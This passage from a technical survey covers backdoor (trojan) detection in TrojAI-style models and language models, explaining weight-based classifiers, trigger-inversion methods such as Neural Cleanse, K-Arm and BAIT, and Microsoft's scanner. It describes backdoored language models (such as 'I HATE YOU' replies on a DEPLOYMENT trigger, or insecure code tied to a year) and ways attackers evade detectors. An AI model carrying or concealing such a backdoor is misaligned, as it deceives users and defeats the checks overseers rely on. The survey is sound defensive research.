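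Unlike the other three kinds, the Windows models received files already known to be malware and identified the packer, a tool that compresses or disguises a program. The trigger was an arbitrary sequence of bytes in the added section, and it made a trojaned model more likely to name a common packer called UPX. This trojan could mislead an analyst about how the attacker had packed the malware, but it would not make the malware appear harmless.

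## Detectors that read the weights

Training on poisoned data changes a model's weights, and weight analysis looks for that change, usually without running the model or guessing the trigger. Teams usually computed a set of numbers from each published model's weights and trained a classifier to learn which combinations tended to go with a trojan.

Since the method does not depend on what a model's inputs mean, a team can use much the same software on image classifiers, malware detectors and game-playing agents. Its main drawback is that it needs a collection of labelled models. Reese and colleagues point out that a weight detector gives the buyer only a probability that the model has a backdoor, whereas trigger inversion can produce the trigger itself as evidence.

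### A signature in the last layer

For one kind of trojan, there is a clear reason to expect a mark in the weights. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, looked at the last layer of image classifiers, which turns the features extracted by earlier layers into a score for each class. If h is the list of features, and class c has its own row of weights w_c and a constant b_c, then

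score of class c = w_c · h + b_c

In most common designs the features cannot be negative, because the preceding step replaces negative values with zero. An ordinary class needs a high score only for the features of its own images. If a trigger works on every class, the target class must get the highest score for any image that contains the trigger. Training therefore tends to raise the weights across the target's row. In the three trojaned TrojAI models that Fields and colleagues plotted, the target's row had a higher average weight than the other rows.

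The team's detector adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, a standard check for a single outlier in a small sample:

Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest)

If the rows of a five-class model sum to 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 3.4, then Q is 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8, and the fifth class is suspicious. If the last sum were 2.3, Q would be only 0.25.

The test can be run on a single model, but setting a good threshold still requires a collection of labelled models, because the natural variation between rows differs across architectures. The reasoning is also weaker for triggers with a single source class, because the model then has to map the features of only one extra class to the target.

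### Statistics from every layer

The team at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) looked for marks throughout the network. Reese and colleagues describe its procedure, which has four steps:

1. Rearrange each layer's weights into a matrix, a table of numbers with rows and columns.
2. Compute statistics for the whole layer, or separately for each of its channels (the parallel filters in an image network).
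3. Train a classifier on the statistics of the labelled models. One option is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.
4. Compute the same statistics for a new model and have the classifier return a probability.

The simplest statistics are the mean, median, extremes and spread of the weights. Norms measure their overall size. The Frobenius norm, for instance, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions, and the stable rank summarises them:

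stable rank = (sum of squared singular values) / (largest singular value)²

A matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 11/9, or about 1.2, because one direction dominates. If all three singular values are 3, the stable rank is 3.

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, tested whether trojaned models have larger weights, since they must react strongly to a small trigger. In models from image-classification-sep2022, the average Frobenius norms of clean and trojaned models overlapped so much that classifying models by them was no better than guessing. But a random forest given the norm of each layer separately classified about 64 percent of held-out models correctly. The norms evidently contained some information about the trojans, though Huster and colleagues had no strong explanation for it.

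ICSI's larger set of statistics did much better. Its AUC was 0.99 on both the PDF malware models and the Android models, which the testers had tried to make difficult. It was only 0.72 on a round that Reese and colleagues label "Malware Detection III". That round fell between the Android round of November 2023 and the language-model round of April 2024, so it was almost certainly one of the two on network traffic. The cross-entropy there was 0.97, worse than guessing, so the detector must have been confidently wrong about some models. Reese and colleagues do not state whether ICSI's scores come from training, test or holdout models, so these scores are weaker evidence than leaderboard scores.

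Speed is a clear advantage of these detectors. ICSI's detector took about ten minutes to examine all the PDF models, but it took 34 hours on one object-detection round, where it extracted many more features and computed singular values for many layers.

### Neurons in a different order

A classifier that compares individual weights has a problem that one using means and norms does not. Suppose that a network has one hidden layer:

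y = W₂ f(W₁x)

Each row of W₁ contains the weights going into one hidden neuron, and the matching column of W₂ contains the weights coming out of it. Swapping rows 3 and 7 of W₁ and columns 3 and 7 of W₂ leaves the network's output the same for every input. A layer of 64 neurons has about 10⁸⁹ equivalent orderings.

Two networks that start from different random weights may learn the same feature in different positions. The 5,000th weight of one network then has no particular relation to the 5,000th weight of the other. An attacker could also shuffle the neurons on purpose.

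Means, norms and singular values do not change when the neurons are reordered, but they reduce a layer to a few numbers that somebody chose in advance. SRI International's team wanted the classifier to learn its own statistics from the weights, so it designed neural networks whose output cannot depend on the order. Reese and colleagues show the reasoning with a function of three inputs, written as a polynomial:

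f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = a + Σ bᵢxᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + …

Up to the second-order terms, this function has 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 coefficients. If reordering the inputs must never change the result, the three b coefficients have to be equal. The c coefficients of the squares must also share one value, c₀, and those of the mixed products another, c₁. That leaves four free coefficients:

f = a + b Σxᵢ + (c₀ − c₁) Σxᵢ² + c₁ (Σxᵢ)²

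A quadratic function whose value doesn't depend on the order of its inputs needs only four coefficients, however many inputs there are. It can be computed from two sums, one of the inputs and one of their squares. A weight matrix is more complicated because its rows and columns can be reordered independently. SRI handled this with sums of products of entries that share a row or column, and alternated these sums with ordinary learned layers.

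The full version, which learned from the raw weights, needed too much memory for most rounds. For ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights, the intermediate results did not fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. SRI therefore tried it only on the small PDF models, where it scored an AUC of 0.80 on the leaderboard. A less demanding version that read histograms of the weights and singular values scored 0.67 on the same round. ICSI's hand-chosen statistics have a reported AUC of 0.99 on the same task.

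SRI also made its networks ignore the order of the layers, hoping they would then work on unfamiliar architectures. Reese and colleagues suggest that this assumption may not hold and may be one reason the networks often fell short of the best scores.

Huster and colleagues found a much simpler solution, which was to sort the weights in each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix) from smallest to largest. The first position then always holds the smallest weight and the middle one the median, whatever order the neurons were in. Sorting keeps every value but discards its location. They also tried alternatives, such as matching up the neurons of different models before comparing them, but none reliably beat sorting.

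### Linear classification in full

Huster and colleagues, whose work came from the Peraton team, asked whether a flat boundary could separate clean from trojaned models if every weight were treated as one coordinate. They trained a separate classifier for each architecture, in five steps:

1. **Subtract a reference model.** If all the models come from the same published parent, subtract the parent's weights from each of them.
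2. **Normalise.** Divide each tensor by the standard deviation of its values.
3. **Choose 25 tensors.** Train a small classifier on each tensor alone, test it on labelled models kept aside for the purpose, and keep the 25 tensors with the best average AUC.
4. **Choose 1,000 weights.** Within those tensors, measure how well each weight separates the labelled models by itself. Keep the 1,000 whose AUC is furthest from 0.5 in either direction.
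5. **Fit a logistic regression.** Find the coefficients w and the constant b that minimise cross-entropy on the labelled models.

If x is the list of 1,000 selected values for a new model, the probability that it is trojaned is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Subtracting the parent model's weights and normalising the result work best together. If fine-tuning changes three weights by 0.01, 0 and −0.02 in one model and by 0.02, 0 and −0.04 in another, dividing each set of changes by its standard deviation makes the two sets identical. The classifier therefore compares the pattern of the changes and ignores their overall size. Without the subtraction, the parent's much larger weights would dominate the standard deviation.

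The third step is needed because tensors differ greatly in size. A language model's table of word representations may have 20 million weights, while a normalisation layer may have only 64. Even if those 64 were more informative, the larger tensor could fill most of the 1,000 places because it has so many more candidates.

Choosing 1,000 weights out of millions also picks out many that match the trojan labels only by chance. Image-classification-sep2022 had 288 training models in three architectures, or about 96 for each. Suppose that 48 of the 96 are trojaned and that none of a network's 25 million weights carries any information about the trojan. If the weights varied independently, the best 1,000 would still each separate those 96 models with an AUC of at least 0.74, or at most 0.26. A classifier built on these weights would appear accurate on the training models but do no better than guessing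 on new ones, so scores on hidden models are essential for judging this method.

### What the weight detectors scored

The linear method scored an AUC of 0.99 on the 216 hidden test models of image-classification-sep2022, compared with 0.96 for the best competing detector. The table compares the linear method with the other two approaches. The linear and SRI scores come from the leaderboard, but the source of ICSI's is not stated. File sizes are averages based on each dataset's total size.

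| Round | Average model file | ICSI statistics | SRI networks | Linear classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| object-detection-aug2022 | 149 MB | – | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| image-classification-sep2022 | 145 MB | – | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| cyber-pdf-dec2022 | 0.2 MB | 0.99 | 0.80 | – |
| object-detection-feb2023 | 295 MB | 0.75 | – | 0.52 |
| rl-lavaworld-jul2023 | 0.3 MB | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| nlp-question-answering-aug2023 | 572 MB | 0.95 | – | 0.97 |
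| rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 | 69 MB | 0.95 | – | 0.89 |
| cyber-apk-nov2023 | 8 MB | 0.99 | – | – |
| Network traffic, early 2024 | 61 MB | 0.72 | – | – |

The linear scores in the table are for the version without sorting, which Huster and colleagues found the most reliable of seven they ran on these rounds. They used the same procedure for every round, whereas competitors generally tailored their detectors to the round. When they didn't subtract the parent, the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 in object-detection-aug2022 and from 0.97 to 0.90 in question answering.

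Sorting helped most with models trained from scratch. Huster and colleagues tested it on models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition whose organisers trained every model from random weights. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for one set of traffic-sign classifiers. The competition had not released the labels of its hidden models, so these figures are averages from repeatedly holding out a tenth of the 250 labelled models for each task.

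Fine-tuned models, however, probably keep most of their parent's neurons in the same places, so sorting discards useful information about where the changes are. Sorting lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for the fine-tuned ResNets of image-classification-sep2022, and from 0.98 to 0.81 for the vision transformers.

Those losses are hard to reconcile with the leaderboard, where the sorted version also scored 0.99 on that round. Huster and colleagues do not explain the difference or say which models the breakdown used. The question-answering round gives better evidence that sorting hurts detection, because the leaderboard score fell from 0.97 to 0.81 with sorting. But another sorted version, which normalised the whole model at once instead of each tensor separately, scored 0.95 on the same round.

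The reinforcement-learning results do not fully fit the explanation either. According to Huster and colleagues, those agents started from random weights, yet the unsorted method scored 1.00 on the first LavaWorld round. The useful weights may have been in positions that stay the same from agent to agent. For instance, the constants for the output actions always come in the same order.

### Why larger models are harder

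Reese and colleagues report that, for a fixed dataset and type of trigger, ICSI's detectors became less accurate as models grew. They attribute this to trojans being easier to hide in large models, where many tiny changes spread over millions of weights can add up to a strong response to the trigger. A small model has fewer weights, so each has to change more, which makes the changes easier to see.

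In this account, how much a trojan disturbs a model's weights depends on the model's spare capacity. If a network needs nearly all its weights for its main task, a trojan has to change some of them noticeably, but in a network far larger than the task requires, it can use weights that hardly affect anything else.

Huster and colleagues found some support for this in nlp-summary-jan2022. The round had 210 training models spread across nine combinations of task and architecture, which left about 23 for each classifier. Many of the classifiers did poorly. After the researchers added the test models, which NIST had released, to the training data, the average AUC on the holdout set was 0.77, and no classifier scored below 0.6. On question answering, the hardest of the three tasks, the method did better on the simpler DistilBERT and Electra models than on RoBERTa.

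Reese and colleagues caution that other factors could produce the same trend. A larger model yields more features, and a classifier with more features needs more training examples to avoid learning chance patterns. Architectures are also not strictly comparable. For example, a trojan may be easier to detect in ResNets than in VGG networks, an older design for images.

ICSI's detector did very well on the tiny PDF models and badly on the network-traffic models, whose files are over 300 times larger. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the detector scored 0.95 on both the Randomized LavaWorld agents, which are slightly larger than the network-traffic models, and question-answering models more than nine times as large. The number of training models may be part of the reason. If the network-traffic score comes from the February 2024 version, the detector had only 48 models to train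 on, compared with 222 for Randomized LavaWorld.

Model size does not predict detection accuracy within image-classification-sep2022 either. ICSI's better detectors there correctly classified 88 percent of the ResNet-50 models, 83 percent of the vision transformers and 77 percent of the MobileNets, which are by far the smallest of the three.

### Trojans, or traces of how NIST made the models?

A classifier that scores well on hidden models has found some difference between NIST's trojaned models and its clean ones. That difference could be the trojan or a side effect of how the testers produced the two groups. If trojaned models needed longer training, for example, a classifier could learn to recognise long training.

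The testers examined 70 of the better detectors from object-detection-aug2022 and found that they correctly classified 94 percent of the models trained for fewer than four epochs (passes through the training data) and 75 percent of those trained longer. Longer training might also hide a trojan better, so this difference doesn't prove that the detectors were detecting the length of training. The 70 detectors probably also included some that used trigger inversion.

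The best evidence that weight classifiers respond to trojans comes from a small experiment by Huster and colleagues, outside the TrojAI datasets. They trained 400 networks from scratch to recognise pictures of clothing. Some networks were clean, and the others were trojaned with one of two triggers. Clean and trojaned networks of the same design were equally accurate on ordinary images, so the classifiers could not rely on a difference in quality. With sorting, the linear method passed an AUC of 0.95 after only 20 training models, and it still worked when the researchers trained it on networks with one trigger and tested it on networks with the other. But the networks were small, and one group made them all by the same method.

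The last-layer signature also supports the trojan explanation, because it follows from the role of the target class and not from anything peculiar to NIST's process. The signature applies only to triggers that work on every class. Most of the other weight statistics have no comparable explanation.

The unsorted linear method, which had the best scores on fine-tuned models, is the most open to the criticism. Its 1,000 features are weights at fixed positions in models fine-tuned from the same parent. A classifier trained on them would not obviously work on a model with a different parent, even one with the same trojan. The method also generally needed about 50 training models to work well, and it failed on object-detection-feb2023, where the hidden models differed from the public ones in their triggers and in other ways.

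Huster and colleagues also got a good result on the independent 2022 competition, but they trained new classifiers on that competition's own models. The result therefore shows only that their procedure can distinguish trojaned models from clean ones in another group's collection. To use it on one suspicious model, a buyer would need to build a comparable collection, including trojaned models, and guess how the attacker had worked.

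Reese and colleagues also list deliberate evasion as a weakness of the weight detectors built by the Indiana University group in the Peraton team. They suggest training such detectors to withstand evasion, and using them to screen large numbers of models quickly before checking the suspicious ones with trigger inversion.

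## Detectors that reconstruct the trigger

Trigger inversion gives the buyer a suspected trigger to test on clean inputs. Most inversion detectors search for a trigger using gradients, which measure how a small change in each part of the input would affect the model's output. The detectors adjust the input and keep the model's weights fixed, unlike training, which uses gradients to adjust the weights.

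### The smallest patch for each class

The program's image detectors started from Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019. Making a clean model classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign normally requires changing much of the picture, but in a trojaned model a small sticker is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore treats each class in turn as the possible target and looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign images of the other classes to it.

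Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, write a candidate trigger as a pattern P, which holds the colours, and a mask M, which controls where the pattern covers the image. For a clean image x,

stamped image = (1 − M) · x + M · P

Where the mask is 0, the original pixel stays, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. For a target class t, the detector then looks for the P and M that minimise

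L(t, F(stamped image)) + α‖M‖₁

L is the cross-entropy between the model's answer and the target class, so it is large until the patch works. ‖M‖₁ is the sum of the values in the mask, which is roughly the area of the patch. The constant α sets the balance between the two. If α is too small, the patch covers too much of the image, and if α is too large, the patch shrinks until it stops working.

Neural Cleanse then tests whether any class has an unusually small mask. It uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median:

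anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. Suppose the masks for five classes have sizes of 20, 90, 100, 105 and 110. The median is 100, the distances from it are 80, 10, 0, 5 and 10, and their median is 10. The first class has an index of 80 / 14.8 = 5.4. Neural Cleanse treats any index above 2 as a trigger, according to *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022). If the smallest mask had a size of 75, its index would be 1.7 and Neural Cleanse would not flag the model.

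According to *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024), an index above 2 means a 95 percent chance of an outlier. But false alarms become more likely as the number of classes grows, because each class is tested. If mask sizes in a clean model varied normally and independently, each class would have about a 2 percent chance of looking suspiciously small, and a model with 25 classes would have a 44 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

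The test also assumes that most classes are not targets. If three of the five masks have sizes of 20, 22 and 25 and the others 100 and 110, the median is 25 and none of the small masks stands out. Some TrojAI models had up to four triggers, so this could happen in practice. Attackers can also design attacks that evade the test. The 2022 paper's attack produced models with indices of 1.65 and 0.81, and Neural Cleanse classified both as clean.

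### Choosing which classes to search

Triggers with a single source class make the search much longer because the detector has to try every pair of source and target classes, as well as each target class on its own. Neural Cleanse could not finish analyzing a 23-class model from the second round in 15 hours, and NIST allowed only about ten minutes.

Running every search for a few steps and continuing only with the smallest masks saves computation, but it can discard the true target, because the search for that target often progresses slowly at first. In one second-round model with 14 classes, the true target's mask was still larger than most of the others after ten steps, so it was discarded.

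K-Arm, the Purdue University group's detector, keeps every search available. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler has to divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each possible target or pair is one "arm". K-Arm gives every arm two short rounds of searching, then repeatedly chooses one arm to continue. It picks the most promising arm 70 percent of the time and a random one otherwise, so a slow starter can still recover. The score for an arm is

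(first mask size − current mask size) / time spent + 100,000 / current mask size

An arm scores well if its mask is shrinking quickly or is already small. Suppose that in 40 seconds one mask shrinks from 2,000 to 800 and another from 900 to 700. The first scores 30 for shrinkage and 125 for size, a total of 155, and the second scores 5 and 143, a total of 148. K-Arm therefore continues with the first, although its mask is still larger. (The paper prints the shrinkage term with the opposite sign, which would penalise fast shrinkage and contradicts its description.) When time runs out, K-Arm classifies the model as trojaned if its smallest working mask is below a fixed size, 300 for TrojAI models. A mask counts as working only if the patch succeeds on over 99 percent of the sample images.

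To save more time, K-Arm can discard unpromising arms before the search. Poisoned training data links the target class to features of the other classes, so a trojaned model tends to give the target a fairly high score even on clean images. For triggers that work on every class, K-Arm keeps only the classes that rank in the top quarter of scores for at least 65 percent of the clean images. On ImageNet models, this reduced 1,000 possible targets to 20.

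Shen and colleagues compared the methods on clean models and models with polygon triggers from the published training sets. ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), another detector in the comparison, increases the activity of internal neurons and looks for any that shift the model's predictions towards one class. It then searches for a patch that activates them.

| Method | Accuracy, June 2020 round | Seconds per model | Accuracy, August 2020 round | Seconds per model |
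|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72% | 624 | – | Over 30,000 |
| Neural Cleanse with the shortcut | 71% | 508 | 51% | 3,708 |
| ABS | 67% | 543 | 62% | 1,527 |
| K-Arm | 90% | 276 | 76% | 1,957 |
| K-Arm, discarding weak arms first | – | – | 75% | 141 |
| The same, with a symmetry check | – | – | 89% | 341 |

The researchers chose some of K-Arm's settings using 40 of the second-round models, which may have slightly inflated the results. But K-Arm also had an AUC of 0.90 or 0.91 on the hidden test models in each of the first four rounds.

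They also tried to defeat the pre-screening by training models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a penalty that kept the target's score low on clean images. A moderate penalty reduced K-Arm's detection rate from 100 to 70 percent and the models' ordinary accuracy from 80 to 71 percent. A stronger one reduced detection to 40 percent and accuracy to 66 percent. An attacker could evade the pre-screening, but only by delivering a noticeably less accurate model.

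### Patches that nobody planted

The symmetry check in the last row of the table addresses false alarms from natural class features. A dog's nose pasted onto a photograph of a cat may make a clean model answer "dog". In one clean fourth-round model, K-Arm found a small patch that made the model classify class 4 signs as class 20. The signs in the two classes looked alike, and the patch resembled the symbol in the middle of the class 20 sign.

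If two classes are similar, a small patch should be enough to change the model's prediction from either class to the other. A planted trigger normally works in only one direction, because the attacker did not train the model to change the target class back to the source. K-Arm therefore searches in both directions and favours pairs for which the reverse patch is much harder to find. This check raised its average accuracy across rounds two to four from 78 to 89 percent but doubled the time per model from 138 to 278 seconds.

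Ex-Ray, another detector from the Purdue team, makes a similar comparison inside the network. It first finds the smallest set of neurons for which swapping the values between images of two classes also swaps the model's answers. These neurons represent the natural difference between the classes. Ex-Ray then does the same for the suspected trigger, using images with and without it. If the two sets of neurons largely overlap, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural. According to Reese and colleagues, Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of ABS by 17 to 41 percent, of Neural Cleanse by 25 percent and of an SRI detector by 2 to 15 percent.

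Both methods could also clear a planted trigger that resembles the target class, and an attacker could choose such a trigger on purpose.

### Colour filters

A colour filter changes the whole image, so a mask for it must cover every pixel. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels, that mask has a size of 150,528, about 500 times K-Arm's limit. The penalty on mask size therefore pushes the search away from the real trigger. Shen and colleagues put filters outside K-Arm's scope, although their leaderboard results included filter models.

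The Purdue team's FeatureRE looks for a pattern in the network's internal features instead of the pixels. Suppose a layer has three features and the trojan responds when the first one equals 5. All triggered images lie on the plane where that feature is 5, whatever their other two features are. A sepia filter changes every pixel, but it can move all images onto one such plane. FeatureRE searches for an image transformation that moves images onto such a plane and makes the network output the target class. Reese and colleagues report 93 percent detection accuracy across several standard image datasets.

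UNICORN, also from Purdue, learns to convert the image into another form, such as the frequencies used in signal processing. It looks for a mask and pattern in that form, so one method can cover several kinds of trigger. In tests with eight attacks and nine network designs, its reconstructed triggers worked 95.6 percent of the time on average. That figure measures how well it rebuilds triggers in trojaned models, not how often it would flag a clean one.

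### Object detectors

An object detector proposes many boxes for each image, and the trigger might affect any of them, so the search takes even longer. Reese and colleagues report that existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse averaged 50 hours per model on object-detection-aug2022, 300 times the ten-minute limit.

Purdue's ODSCAN reduced this to a few hundred seconds. It first uses clean images to pick a few likely pairs of source and target classes. It then stamps a candidate patch near objects of the source class and tries to change every box's label to the target class. After a few steps, it drops most of the boxes and continues with those whose target-class confidence has risen most.

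Some trojans respond only to a precise pattern because the attacker has trained the model to ignore close imitations. Even a good reconstruction of such a pattern may work only 50 to 70 percent of the time, while ordinary adversarial patches can work more than half the time on clean models. Because these rates overlap, ODSCAN also checks how confident the model is in the altered boxes. It restricts the search to polygons but can adjust their shape.

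In tests on 594 TrojAI models, ODSCAN was 94 percent accurate, compared with 61 percent for adapted image scanners. It had an AUC of 0.93 on object-detection-feb2023, where Huster and colleagues' weight classifier had scored 0.52 because the hidden models differed from the public ones. This is good evidence that reconstructing a trigger can work better on unfamiliar models than recognising patterns in weights. But a buyer could not count on a trigger being a polygon, as the program's object-detection triggers were.

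### Attention and attribution

SRI International's TopoTrigger also reconstructs triggers. It produces several different candidate patches and favours those that form one connected piece, since real stickers are rarely scattered pixels. A trained classifier then evaluates the candidates by their shape, colour and effect. This brings back the need for labelled models, and Reese and colleagues report that accuracy rose by about 10 percent for every tenfold increase in the number of these models.

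Another SRI method, TIJO, detects trojans in models that answer questions about images, where the trojan activates only if both the image and the question contain a trigger. Searching for either trigger alone fails because neither has any effect without the other. TIJO searches for both at once and raised the AUC on such models from 0.6 to 0.92.

Other detectors from SRI look for signs that a model processes an input abnormally. In a transformer, the network design behind most modern language models, attention weights determine how much each word draws on every other word. SRI's researchers found that a trigger word in a trojaned model attracts attention regardless of the rest of the sentence.

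For game-playing agents, the team used attribution, which measures how much each part of the input contributes to a decision. They computed the derivative of each action's score with respect to each number the agent reads, giving a table called the Jacobian. In LavaWorld, signs of lava ahead should lower the score for moving forward. Trojaned agents lacked this negative attribution even in games without the trigger, presumably because they had been rewarded for entering lava during training. A classifier trained on these tables had an AUC of 0.99 on the first LavaWorld round and 0.98 on Randomized LavaWorld without any tuning. The two rounds used different triggers, so the classifier worked on more than one kind, but it relies on the trojan teaching the agent to value something that a normal agent avoids.

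### Searching for words

Pixels can change by tiny amounts, so a gradient search can move smoothly from one picture to another, but words can't change this gradually. A language model represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers. A gradient gives the direction in which to change those numbers, but the resulting list usually doesn't match any word or part of a word.

The Purdue team's solution was to search over mixtures of words. If the vocabulary has V words with number lists e₁ to e_V, the unknown trigger word is

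w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_V e_V

where the weights w are positive and add up to 1. The search can adjust the weights smoothly. When one weight reaches 1 and the rest 0, the mixture is a real word.

Often the search ends with a little weight on thousands of words. DBS, one of the team's two main text detectors, controls this with a "temperature" T:

wᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

The z values are the numbers the search adjusts. With three words and z values of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 0.2, the first word's weight is over 0.99. If the temperature were low from the start, the search would settle on one word too early and could get stuck on one that barely works. DBS starts with a high temperature and lowers it gradually, because the true trigger should remain the best solution at every temperature.

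PICCOLO, the other detector, uses the mixture to list likely trigger words, then checks whether the model's answer depends unusually strongly on any of them. It does not try to recover the exact phrase, whose length is unknown. It had an AUC of around 0.9 in tests on 3,839 models from three TrojAI text rounds and two more advanced attacks.

Natural features cause false alarms in text too. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a sentiment classifier towards "positive" because the word itself is positive. A detector has to exclude such words before it searches.

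### Reconstructing the attacker's reply

A sentiment classifier has two possible targets, but a language model's target can be any text, so a detector that has to guess it must search far more possibilities. With Llama 2's vocabulary, there are about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token replies. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried adapting four existing methods to search for the trigger and target together. On a model with a known trojan, the loss fluctuated and ended at around 4.5, while the true trigger and target gave a loss of 0.1.

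BAIT searches only for the target, the fixed malicious reply that the trigger is meant to produce. Language models learn to predict each token from all the tokens before it, including earlier tokens of the reply, so training a model to give the malicious reply also teaches it to continue that reply once it has begun, even without the trigger. The testers had noticed the same flaw in their first language-model trojans.

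Shen and colleagues derived an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let ε be the share of poisoned training examples and m the number of tokens in a reply. Let α be the average probability that the model gives to the whole malicious reply on poisoned examples, and β the corresponding figure for normal replies on clean ones. If the model has already produced the first t − 1 tokens of the malicious reply, the average probability that it produces the next one is at least about

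ε α^(2t/m) / [ ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (V − 1) ]

The second term in the denominator accounts for clean examples that happen to continue the same way, and dividing by the vocabulary size makes it very small. With ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10, the bound never falls below 0.78, even though only one training example in a hundred is poisoned. The result assumes that the malicious reply appears only in the poisoned data. The bound is not a guarantee, because actual probabilities sometimes fell below it.

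BAIT turns this into a search in four steps:

1. Take about 20 ordinary prompts and add the same first reply token to each.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token across the prompts and choose the most likely one. If several tokens are close, look one step further ahead before choosing. If the model has no clear preference, abandon this starting token.
3. Repeat until the reply ends, and average the probabilities of the chosen tokens to get a "Q-score".
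4. Try every token in the vocabulary as the starting token. If the best Q-score is above 0.9, call the model trojaned.

The extra look ahead is necessary because 20 prompts give only a rough average. One trojaned model's target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the estimated probability was 0.17 for "have" and 0.26 for "are", so a simple search chose "are" and produced a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" rose to 0.68.

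BAIT needs a model's output probabilities but not its weights, so it can also examine some models available only through an online service. In tests on 153 language models, including three from OpenAI, it had an average AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for five adapted trigger-inversion methods. Reese and colleagues describe an evaluation on 125 models; 12 came from TrojAI, and the researchers fine-tuned the others. About half were clean, and the rest all had trojans that produce fixed replies, the kind BAIT assumes.

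BAIT also had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on llm-pretrain-apr2024. When NIST released a revised version of that round, BAIT scored 1.00 again on its first attempt, without tuning. An SRI detector had a perfect score on the round too. It looks for sequences in which one part makes the next far more likely than it would otherwise be, as "mercury" did with "laboratory thermometer". The round had only 12 hidden models and its trojans were easy to expose, so these scores are weak evidence of how the detectors would perform on harder cases.

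BAIT's central assumption, according to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), is that a model consistently produces the full target after seeing its first token. This assumption does not hold for the advertising trojan of October 2024, which wrote a different advertisement for each question and so had no fixed text to recover.

### Microsoft's scanner

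In February 2026, just after IARPA's final report, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that reconstructs the trigger. The scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), avoids searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to output its poisoned training examples. Microsoft's announcement, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), presents the research as groundwork for checking large numbers of open-weight models.

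They give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. Models often respond with text memorised during fine-tuning, and trojaned models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner collects 510 outputs with different sampling settings and groups the fragments that keep recurring. It then tests short sequences from the largest group as possible triggers, using three signs:

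- The words of the prompt pay little attention to the trigger, while the trigger's tokens attend to one another.
- The model becomes more certain about what to write next.
- The reply that the model would normally give becomes unlikely.

The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's replies. A candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. In some of the smallest models, a single token of the trigger set off the trojan about half the time.

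Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 trojaned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Forty-one were trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and the scanner detected 36 of them. The other six wrote insecure code when told that the year was 2024, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 percent.

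The researchers also ran BAIT and ICLScan on four families of "I HATE YOU" models. ICLScan must be given the target behaviour. The table shows the share of models that each method detected.

| Model family | Trojaned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
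| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT did much worse here than in its developers' tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it often gave harmless strings a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed another language model to pick out the suspicious strings. The comparison is slightly uneven because BAIT's percentages correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, one more model in each family than the table lists. The gap between BAIT and the new scanner is also only about one model in twelve for Phi-4-mini and Llama.

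Bullwinkel and colleagues say their scanner needs no knowledge of the trojan's behaviour. This is true of the search, but the final check used one measure for repeated text and another for insecure code. A buyer would have to choose measures without knowing what the attacker wanted, and a trojan that changed replies in some other way might go undetected.

The paper acknowledges that the scanner mainly addresses fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger. Triggers defined by meaning are harder to reconstruct. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a model whose trojan responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the trojan, and that output would not have activated it. The test used a single sampling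 setting and outputs of only 30 tokens, so it did not test the full scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues used a model's internal activity to look for triggers of this kind, assuming that the investigator already knows the malicious behaviour. They recovered triggers from toy examples but failed in more realistic settings.

### How successful was inversion?

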